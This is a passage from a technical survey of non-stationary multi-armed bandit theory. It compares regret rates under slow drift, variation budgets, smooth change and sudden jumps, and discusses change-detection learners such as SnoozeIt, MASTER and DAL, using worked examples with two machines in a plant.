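Such a guarantee is useful only if the loss it allows is small enough. At δ = 0.000001, Rexp3's guarantee for two machines is the 0.052 per round found above. At δ = 0.001 it is about 0.52 per round, which is worthless because a plant would lose at most 0.5 per round by tossing a coin to choose its machine.

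Some papers report sublinear regret for slow drift, but they let δ shrink as the horizon T grows. If δ is T^(−κ), then δ^(1/3)T equals T^(1−κ/3), which is sublinear for any positive κ. Such a theorem compares a series of ever slower machines and does not guarantee that regret per round will fall on a given machine. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* proves such a theorem, with the weaker rate T^(1−κ/4) up to a logarithm, for a learner that alternates between exploring and committing. In a block of b rounds, the learner tries each arm about b^(2/3) times and then uses whichever did best. Exploration takes up a share of the block of order b^(−1/3), the noise in the estimates is of the same order, and the bias from drift is of order δb. These losses balance at b = δ^(−3/4), where the loss per round is of order δ^(1/4). At δ = 0.000001, that is about 0.03, compared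 with 0.01 at the δ^(1/3) rate. The loss is larger because the learner estimates the means from its exploration rounds alone.

Suk lists bounds of order δ^(1/3)T or δ^(1/4)T, going back to 2014, that all require the learner to know δ. Suk's own result gives the minimax rate for K arms as (Kδ)^(1/3)T + √(KT), up to logarithms, and does not require knowing δ. The second term is the stationary rate, which dominates when δ is very small. Lower rates are possible when the drift is smoother.

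### Letting eliminated arms return

These rates describe the worst case. In a stationary problem, a learner does much better when one arm is clearly the best. *On Slowly-varying Non-stationary Bandits* (Krishnamurthy and Gopalan, 2021) gives the first bound that reflects this advantage under drift, for two arms and a learner that knows δ.

One approach to drift starts from successive elimination, a standard algorithm for stationary problems. As Slivkins describes, it plays the remaining arms in turn until the data show that one is worse, then never plays that arm again. Under drift, the eliminated arm may later become the better one, but the drift limit bounds how soon that can happen. Each mean moves by at most δ per round, so the gap between two arms changes by at most 2δ, and a lead of f lasts for at least f/(2δ) rounds.

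Krishnamurthy and Gopalan's algorithm, SnoozeIt, uses this fact to set a date for the arm's return. Each episode goes as follows.

1. The learner alternates between the two arms until their recent averages differ by clearly more than the noise. Call the number of rounds this takes τ.
2. Passing the test implies, with high probability, that at some point in those rounds the better arm led by about 4√(ln T / τ).
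3. The learner therefore leaves out the worse arm until (2/δ)√(ln T / τ) rounds after the episode began. If that date has already passed, it leaves out neither.
4. The arm returns, and a new episode starts with fresh data.

Suppose that machine A is better than B by about 0.2, with δ = 0.000001 and a horizon of a million rounds. The test needs about 11,000 batches on each machine, or 22,000 rounds. It then guarantees a lead of 0.1, which cannot disappear in fewer than 50,000 rounds, so the plant uses only A for the remaining 28,000 of those rounds. It loses about 2,200 while alternating between the machines and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.044 per round over the 50,000 rounds. If δ were 0, the plant would never return to B, and SnoozeIt would behave like ordinary successive elimination.

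The worst case depends on τ, the length of the alternating phase. The arms cannot have been far apart while the test had not passed, so the proof bounds the regret of an episode by 1 + 6√(τ ln T). When τ is small, the lead is large and the absence is long, and dividing the main term by the length of the episode gives at most 3δτ per round. When τ is large, there is no time for an absence, and the regret is at most 6√(ln T / τ) per round. The two bounds are equal when τ is about 1.6 · δ^(−2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), where both are about 4.8 · (δ ln T)^(1/3). The total regret is therefore of order Tδ^(1/3)(ln T)^(1/3).

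The instance-dependent bound, which depends on the actual means instead of the worst case, replaces the gap with Krishnamurthy and Gopalan's "detectable gap". This is the largest λ for which the difference between the arms, averaged over roughly the last 144 ln T / λ² rounds, is at least λ. A large gap that has just opened is therefore not yet detectable. The bound divides the horizon into blocks of about 1.6 · δ^(−2/3)(ln T)^(1/3) rounds, takes the smallest detectable gap λ in each block, and sums a constant times ln T / λ over the blocks.

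With only one block, the bound gives the usual logarithmic regret. This requires δ to be at most about 2√(ln T) / T^(3/2). Over a million rounds, the limit is about 0.0000000074 per round, so no mean can move by more than 0.0074 over the entire horizon. Logarithmic regret therefore holds only when the environment is almost stationary. For a fixed δ, the number of blocks grows with T, and the bound is linear in T even if the arms stay far apart. Ignoring logarithms, the bound per round is then of order δ^(2/3)/λ, which improves on δ^(1/3) when λ is large.

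Krishnamurthy and Gopalan also prove that no learner can guarantee a loss of lower order than δ^(1/3)T, using means that drift gradually. They divide the horizon into blocks of m rounds. One arm always has mean 1/2. The other either stays at 1/2 too or rises steadily for half of the block, to a peak 1/(4√m) above 1/2, and then comes back down. That peak is too low to detect reliably from m rounds of data, so the learner plays the wrong arm for a good part of the block and loses an amount of order √m. The slope of the rise is 1/(2m^(3/2)), and setting it equal to δ gives m = (2δ)^(−2/3). Over T/m blocks the loss adds up to order T/√m, which is δ^(1/3)T. Besbes and colleagues found the same rate for a budget of V = δT, so in the worst case, knowing that every step is small does not improve the rate.

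The upper and lower bounds grow with δ at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. At δ = 0.000001, a block has about 6,300 rounds and the peak is about 0.003. The proof's steps then give an unavoidable loss of about 0.0001 per round, several hundred times less than Rexp3's guarantee of 0.052. A plant's operators can therefore use the theory to predict how the loss from drift grows with δ, but not to estimate its size closely.

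In experiments over about 160,000 rounds, Krishnamurthy and Gopalan used a version of SnoozeIt that leaves arms out for longer. When the arms were well separated and the same one stayed best, SnoozeIt and a sliding-window learner did better than Rexp3 and EXP3.S. They also compared four environments with different values of δ, in which faster drift also produced larger gaps. Regret did not rise with δ, because larger gaps are easier to detect and let the algorithm leave arms out for longer. When the maximum gap was the same in all environments, regret did rise with δ. So δ alone predicts regret poorly, because regret also depends on how much of the time the arms have similar mean rewards.

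### When two arms cross

In a stationary problem with gap Δ, the regret from an inferior arm is of order ln T / Δ. After a jump, the new best arm may immediately be far ahead. Under slow drift, where each arm's mean moves by at most δ per round, the gap must shrink to 2δ or less before the best arm changes. A bound containing 1/Δ, with Δ the smallest gap over the horizon, is then useless. For this reason, *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* takes the smallest gap as an input when the environment jumps but not when it drifts.

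The remedy is to stop trying to tell nearly equal arms apart. In each block, the paper sets a threshold σ that covers both the noise and the drift. Playing an arm within σ of the best adds at most σ to the regret each round, however often the learner does it. The proof therefore only needs to show that the learner will recognise arms that are worse by more than σ, and their gaps are large enough for that. Slivkins's stationary bound for gaps of any size uses the same technique.

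A single crossing causes only a modest loss. Suppose that A is falling and B rising, each by 0.000001 per round, so that the gap changes by 0.000002 per round. If the plant stays with A until B is ahead by 0.01, about the smallest lead detectable from the data, it uses the wrong machine for 5,000 rounds at an average loss of 0.005, or 25 units of yield in total. If the machines cross once in a million rounds, this loss is negligible. But if the trends reverse each time the lead reaches 0.01, the machines cross every 10,000 rounds, and the plant can go on losing about 0.0025 per round indefinitely. Losses under drift are large when the gap stays near δ^(1/3), which is too small to detect within the useful window but large enough for the losses to add up.

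Crossings also weaken the instance-dependent bound. The detectable gap is an average of signed differences, so in a window that contains a crossing, A's earlier lead and B's present one partly cancel. Suk points out that Krishnamurthy and Gopalan's rate can therefore be as large as √T in environments where a learner could do much better. Suk instead asks whether some arm is safe, meaning its total loss over any h consecutive rounds stays below about √(Kh). If one arm is safe throughout, the other arms may cross it and each other any number of times. A randomised form of successive elimination, which does not need to know δ, then has regret of order √(KT ln T) at most, and much less when the unsafe arms are clearly worse. With two machines and a million rounds, a machine that always stays within 0.001 of the better one is safe. The plant could use it for the entire horizon without finding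 out which machine was ahead, and lose no more than 1,000.

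## Is drift harder than sudden change, or only harder to analyse?

A learner can keep its worst-case regret near √(KLT) if the environment has L stable segments, and near (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) if the means move by at most V in total. As an example that ignores constants and logarithms, suppose two plants each have two machines and run for a million rounds. In the first plant, nine jumps of 0.3 separate ten stable segments. In the second, one machine's mean yield moves by 0.000001 in every round.

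| Plant | L | V | √(KLT) | (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten segments | 10 | 2.7 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| Constant drift | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,400,000 | 12,600 |

For the first plant, the bound based on the number of segments is about a quarter of the bound based on the budget. For the second, the segment bound exceeds a million, more than any plant could lose, so it guarantees nothing. The budget bound still limits the second plant's loss to about 1.3 per cent of a batch per round.

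The gap between the better guarantees, 4,500 for jumps and 12,600 for drift, depends on the choice of ten segments, so it does not show that drift is almost three times as hard. With 79 segments, the guarantee for jumps would also be about 12,600. Neither class of environments is simply a harder version of the other, because each includes environments that the other excludes. Ten segments separated by jumps of 1 have V = 9, which exceeds the drift budget of 2.7, while a slow drift within that budget can have a million segments. Raising the budget to 9 would include every ten-segment environment, but it would also raise the budget bound to 26,200.

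### The hardest case for a variation budget

Besbes and colleagues prove their lower bound for a variation budget using environments that change only in sudden jumps. They divide the horizon into blocks of h rounds. At the start of each block, they pick one arm at random, independently of the past, and set its mean to 1/2 + ε for the whole block. Every other arm has mean 1/2. Data from earlier blocks therefore don't help a learner find the current best arm, even if it knows when each block begins.

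The lead ε is of order √(K/h), which is too small to detect reliably within h rounds. The learner therefore plays inferior arms for much of each block and loses reward of order hε, or √(Kh). A new block moves the means by at most ε, so the environment stays within its budget if the number of blocks times ε is at most V.

For two machines and V = 1, we can use 200 blocks of 5,000 rounds with a lead of 0.005. If the plant uses each machine for half of a block, the difference between the two average yields has a standard deviation of about 0.014, almost three times the lead. The stationary lower bound of √(Kh)/20 comes from a problem with this lead, so the plant's expected loss is at least 5 per block and 1,000 over the horizon.

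The jumps would be easier to handle if they were either fewer and larger or more numerous and smaller. Suppose there are m jumps of size V/m. A learner that restarts at every jump loses about √(KmT). A learner that always uses the same arm loses at most TV/m, because in this construction no arm is ever more than one jump behind the best. With V = 1, the two amounts are as follows.

| Number of jumps | Size of each | Loss if the learner restarts | Loss if it ignores them |
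|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4,500 | 100,000 |
| 79 | 0.0127 | 12,600 | 12,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 44,700 | 1,000 |

The learner can choose the cheaper method, so the environment does most damage when both cost the same. That happens at

m = V^(2/3) T^(1/3) K^(−1/3).

Using this number as L in the rate for stable segments gives

√(K · V^(2/3) T^(1/3) K^(−1/3) · T) = (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

which is the rate for drift. The 200 blocks of the earlier example differ from the 79 here only because of constants. The budget rate is therefore the rate for stable segments at the worst number of segments that the budget allows. With a fixed V, that number grows like T^(1/3), which is why the regret grows faster than √T. Besbes and colleagues make the same point when they note that their hard case spreads the allowed variation over many changes.

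### Dividing drift into segments

An arbitrary drift can also be divided into segments and measured by how many there are. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) counts only the changes that force a learner to start exploring again, called significant shifts. A significant shift ends a segment when no arm is still safe, meaning that each has lost at least about √(Kn) over some n consecutive rounds since the segment began.

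Each phase uses up some of the variation budget. If a phase lasts h rounds, an arm that was best at the start can become unsafe only if it has at some point been behind by at least √(K/h). The gap between two arms changes by at most twice the movement of the means, so the means must have moved by at least half of √(K/h), which is more for short phases than for long ones. With two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, at most about 126 phases can be completed, even though the means may change in every round.

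Suk and Kpotufe show that a learner can achieve regret of order √K times the sum of the square roots of the phase lengths, up to logarithmic factors. Both guarantees follow from this bound by counting phases. The limit on the number of phases gives the budget rate, and the √(KLT) rate follows because there are never more phases than stable segments.

Counting phases also shows how far the budget bound can overstate the regret from a particular drift. Suppose that A's mean yield falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a million rounds while B's stays at 0.5. The budget is 1, which gives a bound of 12,600. But the machines cross only once, so there are only two phases, and √(KLT) with L = 2 gives 2,000, about the same as for a single jump.

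### When the slope also changes gradually

The staircase of Besbes and colleagues contains jumps, so a limit on how far a mean can move per round rules it out. But the rate stays the same, because replacing the jumps with sloping ramps, like those in Krishnamurthy and Gopalan's lower bound, weakens the bound by only a constant factor. In the staircase with 79 blocks, the lead is about 0.0126, and a mean that moves by 0.000001 per round can move that far within one block of 12,600 rounds.

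To make the problem easier, an environment has to satisfy a stronger condition. Write the mean reward of an arm as a function f of the elapsed share of the horizon, u = t/T. Hölder smoothness with exponent β = 1 and coefficient λ means that

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ λ|u − v| for all u and v.

This is Lipschitz change, with a drift limit of λ/T per round. For β = 2 the slope of f must satisfy the same inequality, for β = 3 the slope of the slope must, and so on. If β = 2 and λ = 1 over a million rounds, the rate at which a machine's yield falls can change by at most 10^(−12) per round. A machine that starts out stable would take all million rounds to reach a decline of 0.000001 per round.

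Jia, Xie and colleagues were the first to show, in *Smooth Non-stationary Bandits* (2023, revised 2024), that this extra smoothness lowers the achievable regret. For β = 1 the rate is T^(2/3), the same as for jumps with a fixed budget. For β = 2 their learner has regret of order T^(3/5), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/5) is about 4,000.

Their method, budgeted exploration, divides the horizon into epochs of b rounds. In each epoch, a learner with two arms does the following.

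1. It alternates between the arms and keeps track of the difference between their total rewards.
2. It stops exploring when that difference reaches a preset budget, of order √b up to a logarithm.
3. It uses the leading arm for the rest of the epoch, then starts again with fresh data.

The budget limits the loss from exploration while one arm stays ahead. If A is much better than B, their totals diverge quickly and the learner stops exploring early. If they are nearly equal, the learner may alternate between them for the whole epoch, but it loses little per round. The loss from exploration is therefore about √b per epoch, or 1/√b per round.

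The remaining danger is that the arms cross after the learner has committed to one of them. Suppose that B overtakes A just after the plant has settled on A, and that B's lead then grows by s per round. By the end of the epoch the plant has lost about sb²/2. Under a drift limit alone, the machines could cross back in the next epoch at the same speed, and so on indefinitely. But if the slope of the gap can change by at most c per round, B's lead lasts for at least 2s/c rounds. Spread over those rounds, the loss is

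(sb²/2) / (2s/c) = cb²/4 per round.

The speed s cancels out because a faster crossing causes a larger loss, but the machines then take longer to turn around and cross again. If they cross several times within one epoch, the gap stays of order cb² throughout, so the loss per round is again of that order. Jia and colleagues' proof relies on the same trade-off, spreading the loss at a crossing over the time that must pass before the next one.

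The loss from exploration, 1/√b, equals cb² when b = c^(−2/5), and the loss per round is then of order c^(1/5). With c = 10^(−12), an epoch lasts about 63,000 rounds and the loss is about 0.004 per round, compared with 10,000 rounds and 0.01 under a drift limit of 0.000001. The learner can use a longer memory because the trend is guaranteed not to reverse quickly, even though the learner never estimates the trend.

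Sine waves stretched over the horizon satisfy the condition for β = 2, so a learner designed for smooth drift can achieve T^(3/5) regret on them. When Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on such waves with a fixed budget, its regret grew like T^0.70, which is faster than necessary.

### The general rate and a conjecture

Jia and colleagues also prove that regret of order T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) is unavoidable for every whole number β. Suk extends the lower bound to every positive β and works out how it depends on K and λ. The environment again consists of M independent blocks, but one arm's lead now rises and falls as a smooth bump. A bump that fits into 1/M of the horizon can be at most about λM^(−β) high. The learner cannot reliably detect it if that height is below √(KM/T), so the hardest number of blocks is

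M = (λ²T/K)^(1/(2β+1)),

and the regret is of order √(KMT). The table shows what this gives for two machines, a million rounds and λ = 1.

| β | What changes gradually | Blocks M | Rounds per block | √(KMT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The yield | 79 | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| 2 | The slope of the yield | 14 | 72,500 | 5,300 |
| 3 | The slope of the slope | 6.5 | 153,000 | 3,600 |
| Stationary | Nothing | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 |

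Smooth drift with β = 2 is therefore equivalent to about 14 stable segments, and with β = 3 it is equivalent to fewer than the ten segments of the first plant. The lower bound matches the guarantee for budgeted exploration at β = 2, up to logarithmic factors. Jia and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound also gives the correct rate for β = 3 and above, but they had no learner that matched it there.

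Suk supplies one for every positive β, without requiring β or λ as input. The proof shows that smooth environments have few significant shifts, so the learner that Suk and Kpotufe had already built achieves the rate. It uses Rolle's theorem, which states that a smooth curve that is zero at two points has zero slope somewhere between them. If β = 2 and a gap is zero twice within H rounds, its slope is zero somewhere between, and the gap cannot exceed about λ(H/T)² during those rounds. A phase can end only after the gap has reached about √(K/H). These two conditions require H to be at least of order K^(1/5)T^(4/5)λ^(−2/5), which for the plant is the 72,500 rounds in the table. For larger β, the proof uses more zeros and higher derivatives.

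Taken literally, this does not settle the conjecture, because the two papers require different quantities to be smooth. Jia and colleagues require smooth mean rewards. Suk requires each arm's shortfall from the current best arm to be smooth, but lets the rewards be arbitrarily rough. If arm A overtakes arm B at an angle, B's shortfall is zero until the crossing and then rises immediately. This puts a kink in the shortfall even if both mean rewards are smooth, and Suk's condition rules out such a kink for β above 1 unless λ grows with the horizon.

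For two arms, we can avoid the kink by applying Suk's argument to the difference between the arms' means, which is smooth whenever both means are. A phase ends only after each arm has been clearly behind at some point, so this difference changes sign in every completed phase. These sign changes give the zeros needed for Rolle's theorem, and the conjectured rate follows, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on β.

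The factor √(β + 1) in the upper bound matters because smoothness alone excludes nothing on a finite horizon. Suk points out that a polynomial can pass through any finite sequence of mean rewards, however erratic. Without the factor, the bound would seem to allow the stationary rate in every environment. A polynomial through a million arbitrary points may need β close to a million, which makes the bound larger than the horizon. Smoothness therefore helps only if both β and λ are moderate.

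### Comparing constant rates of change

Results for jumps often promise regret of order √T, while results for a fixed drift limit give regret linear in T. This contrast reflects what the two kinds of theorem hold fixed. If the number of jumps is fixed, jumps become rarer as the horizon grows, whereas a machine with a fixed δ keeps moving at the same speed. If a jump instead occurs every τ rounds, L is T/τ and the rate becomes

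√(K · (T/τ) · T) = T√(K/τ),

which is also linear. The table pairs each frequency of jumps with the speed of drift that gives the same guarantee for two machines.

| One jump every | Drift per round with the same guarantee | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 0.000045 | 0.045 |
| 12,600 rounds | 0.000001 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 rounds | 0.000000045 | 0.0045 |

To halve the loss per round, jumps must become four times rarer, but drift must become eight times slower. Regret still grows linearly when the drift is smooth. If the slope keeps changing by up to c per round forever, the loss stays at about c^(1/5) per round.

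The exponents for drift also appear outside bandit problems. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), which studies optimisation with data from a shifting distribution, cites earlier work by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi on minimising a cost function that changes over time. In that work, too, a constant drift limit ρ leads to a loss of order ρ^(1/3) per period and restarts every ρ^(−2/3) periods. *Don't Look Back in Anger* finds the same exponents in its own problem when drift is intermediate. When drift is fast, the best method puts all its weight on the latest observation, and the error is of order ρ.

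### What "easier" can mean

People who call stable stretches easier may mean that the learner loses less, that the guarantee is simpler to prove, or that the guarantee needs weaker assumptions.

Measured by regret, neither drift nor sudden change is harder in general. By the rates above, the plant loses about 3,600 under smooth drift with β = 3, 4,500 with ten stable segments, 5,300 under smooth drift with β = 2, and 12,600 under either Lipschitz drift or 79 stable segments. Stable stretches have an advantage in regret only when there are few of them.

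There is a stronger case that drift is harder to analyse. Within a stable segment the bias is exactly zero, and the regret bound for a learner that restarts at known change-points follows from little more than the stationary theorem and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. But a setting that allows lower regret can require a harder proof. The proof for Rexp3 under an arbitrary budget takes only a few more lines, since it only has to bound the movement within each batch. Smooth drift allows lower regret, but the proof has to track how the arms' mean rewards cross from one epoch to the next.

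The claim is wrong about assumptions. A theorem for L segments requires the means to be exactly constant between changes. If machine A wears by a billionth per round, the plant has a million segments and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the yield falls by only 0.001 over the whole horizon and the best achievable regret barely changes. A variation budget does cover such wear, and its worst-case regret is higher partly because it covers more environments. A smoothness assumption, by contrast, handles jumps badly. A single jump of 0.3 in a million rounds forces λ up to 300,000 at β = 1, and the smooth rate then gives a regret of about 840,000, compared with 2,000 from the rate for two segments.

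All these results concern choosing the better arm, and drift does more harm when someone also needs to know how much better that arm is now. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, take the rates of Jia and colleagues and Suk as the standard for what choosing well requires, and determine what accurate measurement requires in addition, for β up to 1. If the plant wants an interval of width 0.1 for the current difference between its machines, with β = 1 and λ = 1, batches become too old to use after about 100,000 rounds, so the horizon contains about 11 periods that each need fresh data. Each period takes about 100 batches from each machine, which makes about 2,200 over the whole horizon, compared with 200 if nothing changed. For a width of 0.03, the total rises to about 76,000, six times what choosing well requires. The plant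 needs this many batches even if the same machine is best throughout.

Measurement also depends more on assumptions. Suk's learner achieves the right regret without knowing how smooth the environment is, but Sahu and Wells show that confidence intervals cannot in general adapt this way. If they must remain valid under rough drift, a learner with low regret may have to report wide intervals even when the yields are constant, because it has tried the inferior machine too rarely to rule out a recent change.

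## Can a learner adapt without knowing how the environment changes?

Most of the learners described so far need a number in advance. Sliding-window UCB needs the number of changes, Rexp3 needs the variation budget and SnoozeIt needs the drift limit. A plant's operators rarely know any of these. A learner can instead look for signs of change in the plant's records and restart when it finds them.

### Detecting a jump

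In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025), Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues combine an algorithm for stationary problems, such as UCB, with a separate change detector.

1. The plant runs a test batch on each machine at fixed intervals and lets UCB choose the machine in all other rounds.
2. It keeps a separate history of yields for each machine.
3. It splits each history at every possible point and compares the average yields before and after the split.
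4. If the averages differ by too much at any split, it raises an alarm, deletes all the histories and restarts UCB.

"Too much" depends on how many batches lie on each side. For n yields between 0 and 1, split after the first k, the generalised likelihood ratio test computes

2 · k(n − k)/n · (earlier average − later average)²

and compares the result with a threshold. The factor k(n − k)/n is small if either side has few batches, so a difference based on little data counts for little. The threshold limits false alarms. Because the plant repeats the test every round and at every split, chance alone will sometimes produce a large difference, and the threshold has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon to allow for this. In their simulations, Huang and colleagues use ln(4n^(3/2)√T).

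Suppose A's mean yield falls from 0.60 to 0.30 after 1,000 batches, with a horizon of T = 1,000,000 rounds. If the averages matched the true means exactly, the alarm would come 117 batches after the jump. With enough earlier data, the delay is of order ln T divided by the square of the jump, so a jump of 0.03 takes about a hundred times as long to detect. The plant needs the earlier data to estimate the old mean. If A had run only 80 batches before the jump, the statistic could never exceed 14.4, which is below the threshold, so the plant would never detect the change.

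A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, each of which throws away good data. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a much higher threshold than the one they use in their simulations. In the example with 1,000 earlier batches, the higher threshold is about 90 instead of 19, and the delay grows from 117 batches to about 1,000.

### Testing an idle arm

If B improves while UCB is ignoring it, the plant depends on the test batches to find out. Jones and colleagues balanced the cost of such tests against the cost of delay, but their formula contains the number of changes. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a count of the learner's own alarms. After k − 1 alarms, the share of rounds they spend on tests is proportional to

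√(kK ln T / T).

If this share is exact, the plant starts by testing each machine once every 381 rounds. At that rate, 117 tests of B after its mean jumps by 0.30 would take about 45,000 rounds.

The resulting regret is of order √(KLT ln T), which matches the rate for known change-points except for the logarithm. The theorem requires every change to move at least one mean by some minimum amount. It also requires each segment to be long enough for the learner to detect the change that began it and then build up a history for detecting the next one. For jumps of 0.30, the plant needs about 192 tests of B on each side of a jump. At one test per 381 rounds, the two sets of tests take about 146,000 rounds, so a million rounds have room for about seven segments.

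In simulations, the method worked even when changes came faster than the theorem allows. Huang and colleagues used five arms, 100,000 rounds and jumps of 0.1 to 0.4 at random times. With about 10,200 rounds between changes, one version detected 8.5 of the 9.6 changes in an average run. The best version had a regret of 972, compared with 8,541 for the same bandit algorithm without a detector. With only 32 rounds between changes, the detectors found at most six per cent of them, but the best versions still had lower regret than learners without detection. The proof assumes that a learner that misses one change will miss all later ones. In the simulations, when changes were at least 1,000 rounds apart, the learner typically missed two or three in a row before detecting another.

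The evidence that the forced tests help is weaker. Over ten million rounds, average regret was 20,729 with them and 22,260 without. But Huang and colleagues ran only 20 trials of each, and the difference is smaller than its standard error.

### Detection under drift

Under drift there is no jump to find, but old and new averages still move apart. We can estimate when the detector would notice with a heuristic calculation that ignores noise. Suppose that A drifts steadily by δ per round and the plant uses it in every round. After w rounds, A's mean has moved by δw, and the averages of the older and newer halves of its history differ by δw/2. The test statistic is then δ²w³/8, which reaches a threshold of order ln T when

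w is of order δ^(−2/3)(ln T)^(1/3).

Apart from the logarithm, this is the best window for a learner that knows δ. The detector therefore acts as a periodic restart whose period adjusts to the speed of the drift. At δ = 0.001, the alarm comes after about 520 rounds. At δ = 0.000001, it comes after about 58,000 rounds, roughly six times the window of 10,000 that balances noise against bias. By then, A's mean has moved by 0.058.

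An idle machine can drift much further before the alarm goes off. If the plant tests B once every 381 rounds and B improves by 0.000001 per round, the same calculation gives a delay of about 385,000 rounds, during which B's mean rises by 0.38.

The calculation suggests that a detector should cope with slow drift, but it does not prove a regret bound. The proof for jumps measures each detection delay from a true change-point and needs a stable stretch before that point. If the means move in every round, there is no such point, and the separation condition fails from the start. Huang and colleagues describe efficient learning in slowly changing bandits as a largely open problem.

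Experiments support the heuristic when drift is slow. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to linear bandits and several other models. In one test, the parameters moved in a straight line between two random values over 50,000 rounds. DAL had lower regret than all its competitors, including two methods with optimal regret bounds for drift. But the drift was so slow that, in the linear model, no action's mean reward could move by more than 0.00004 per round.

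*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, tests faster change. It lets the parameters follow a random walk and compares DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method that was given the true total variation. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one reward model and 3.4 times in another. With large steps, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three models, but its regret in the third was still three to four per cent higher. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that slow drift looks stationary over the learner's recent data, whereas fast drift makes the learner's estimates useless before it can detect a change reliably. Their step sizes are not comparable with δ in the calculation above, because the steps of a random walk partly cancel.

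### Looking for changes of every size

A proof that covers drift cannot depend on locating change-points. The learner also needs tests for changes of every size, since short tests miss small changes and long tests are slow to find large ones. AdSwitch (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) was one of the first learners to achieve regret of order √(LT), up to logarithms and a factor for the number of arms, without knowing L. It randomly rechecks arms it has rejected and does not require changes to be well separated.

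Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, build a general method called MASTER from random checks. It runs copies of a stationary algorithm, such as UCB, for different lengths of time. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round makes the decision while the longer ones pause.

The following example ignores constants and logarithms. A block of 2²⁰ rounds, or about a million, contains 1,024 intervals of 1,024 rounds, and MASTER starts a fresh copy in each interval with probability 1/32. A copy of this length can detect changes of about 1/32 and loses about √1,024 = 32 in reward while it learns. The block is expected to contain 32 copies, so their total loss is about 1,024. If an idle arm becomes the best by 1/32, the average wait for the next copy is 32 intervals, or 32,768 rounds, and the loss during the wait is also about 1,024.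 MASTER sets the probabilities so that both losses stay near this level for every copy length. For example, copies of 64 rounds can detect changes of about 1/8, and both losses are again about 1,024, which is the square root of the block length.

MASTER restarts when it detects either of two signs of change. UCB's highest index is an optimistic estimate of the best available mean reward. If a short copy of UCB earns clearly more than the lowest such estimate in the block, some arm must have improved. If the rewards fall clearly short of the estimates, the arms in use must have become worse.

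The analysis divides time into intervals in which the means may move, but by no more than about 1/√h in an interval of h rounds. Movement that small is hidden by the noise. Stable segments meet this condition, and under steady drift the intervals last about δ^(−2/3) rounds, so the argument never has to find a true change-point. For a fixed number of arms, Wei and Luo state a regret bound of

min{√(LT), V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T}

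up to logarithms, without knowledge of L or V. It would give a plant the better of the two guarantees whether its machines jump or drift.

However, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli found an error in the published proof of MASTER's bound while extending change detection to MDPs in *DARLING* (2026). The proof counts how many chances pass before a copy of the right length starts, treating each chance as an independent draw with a known probability. But it counts only chances before the block ends, and an alarm can end the block early. Whether an alarm occurs depends on which copies have already started, so the counted draws are not independent and do not have the assumed probability. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the proof can be easily repaired, so the bound is currently unproved.

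### Tests that cannot fire

MASTER also has a practical problem. Its tests compare quantities between 0 and 1, so the differences can never exceed 1. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, show that the threshold for detecting an improved arm is at least

54(log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T.

At a million rounds this is 15.6, and the threshold for detecting a decline is at least a third of that, so neither test can be triggered. Both can work only if the horizon exceeds 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion with the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two-armed bandits. The regret bound also exceeds the horizon T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴.

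In simulations of 100,000 rounds, MASTER never raised an alarm. Its regret was close to that of a learner that restarted with probability 0.05 in each round. With about ten changes, a likelihood-ratio detector raised about nine alarms. MASTER's tests might raise alarms if their thresholds were lower, but the analysis would no longer apply to them. Huang and colleagues accept a similar compromise by simulating their detector with a lower threshold than their theorem requires.

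### Restarting only when it matters

For ordinary bandits, a learner can have a guarantee for both jumps and drift without using MASTER. Zhang notes that Suk and Kpotufe's learner, which counts significant shifts, achieves both the √(KLT) rate and the budget rate, up to logarithms, without knowing L or V. It removes an arm when the data show it is no longer safe, brings removed arms back for short replays at random times, and restarts when no safe arm is left.

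This can avoid many unnecessary restarts. Suppose the quality of the raw material changes 100 times in a million rounds, raising or lowering both machines' yields equally, and A is always better than B. There are 101 stable segments, so √(KLT) is about 14,200. But there are no significant shifts, so the learner's bound is of order √(KT), about 1,400. A detector that watches each machine's yield would raise alarms for no benefit. Huang and colleagues defend restarting after any detected change, because finding out whether the best arm has changed takes about as much exploration as learning the problem again. This argument is reasonable when a change may well have reversed the order of the arms, but not when most changes affect all arms alike.

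### The cost of monitoring

Garivier and Moulines's lower bound rules out logarithmic regret for a learner that must also respond well to a change. The bound relies on noise, since with noisy rewards the learner needs many observations to recognise an improved arm. Zhang asks what remains when the noise is small or absent.

Let Q be a bound on the total noise, measured by adding up the largest reward variance of any arm in each round. If the learner knows Q and V, the minimax regret is, within one logarithmic factor, the smaller of T and

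K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) · min{V, √V}.

The K term is the regret from trying each arm once, and √(KQ) is the regret from estimating means that stay fixed. The cube-root term comes from estimating means that move. The last term comes from monitoring arms that may improve while they are not being played, so it does not contain Q. The table gives the last three terms for two arms, a million rounds and V = 1.

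| Standard deviation of a yield | Estimating fixed means | Estimating moving means | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
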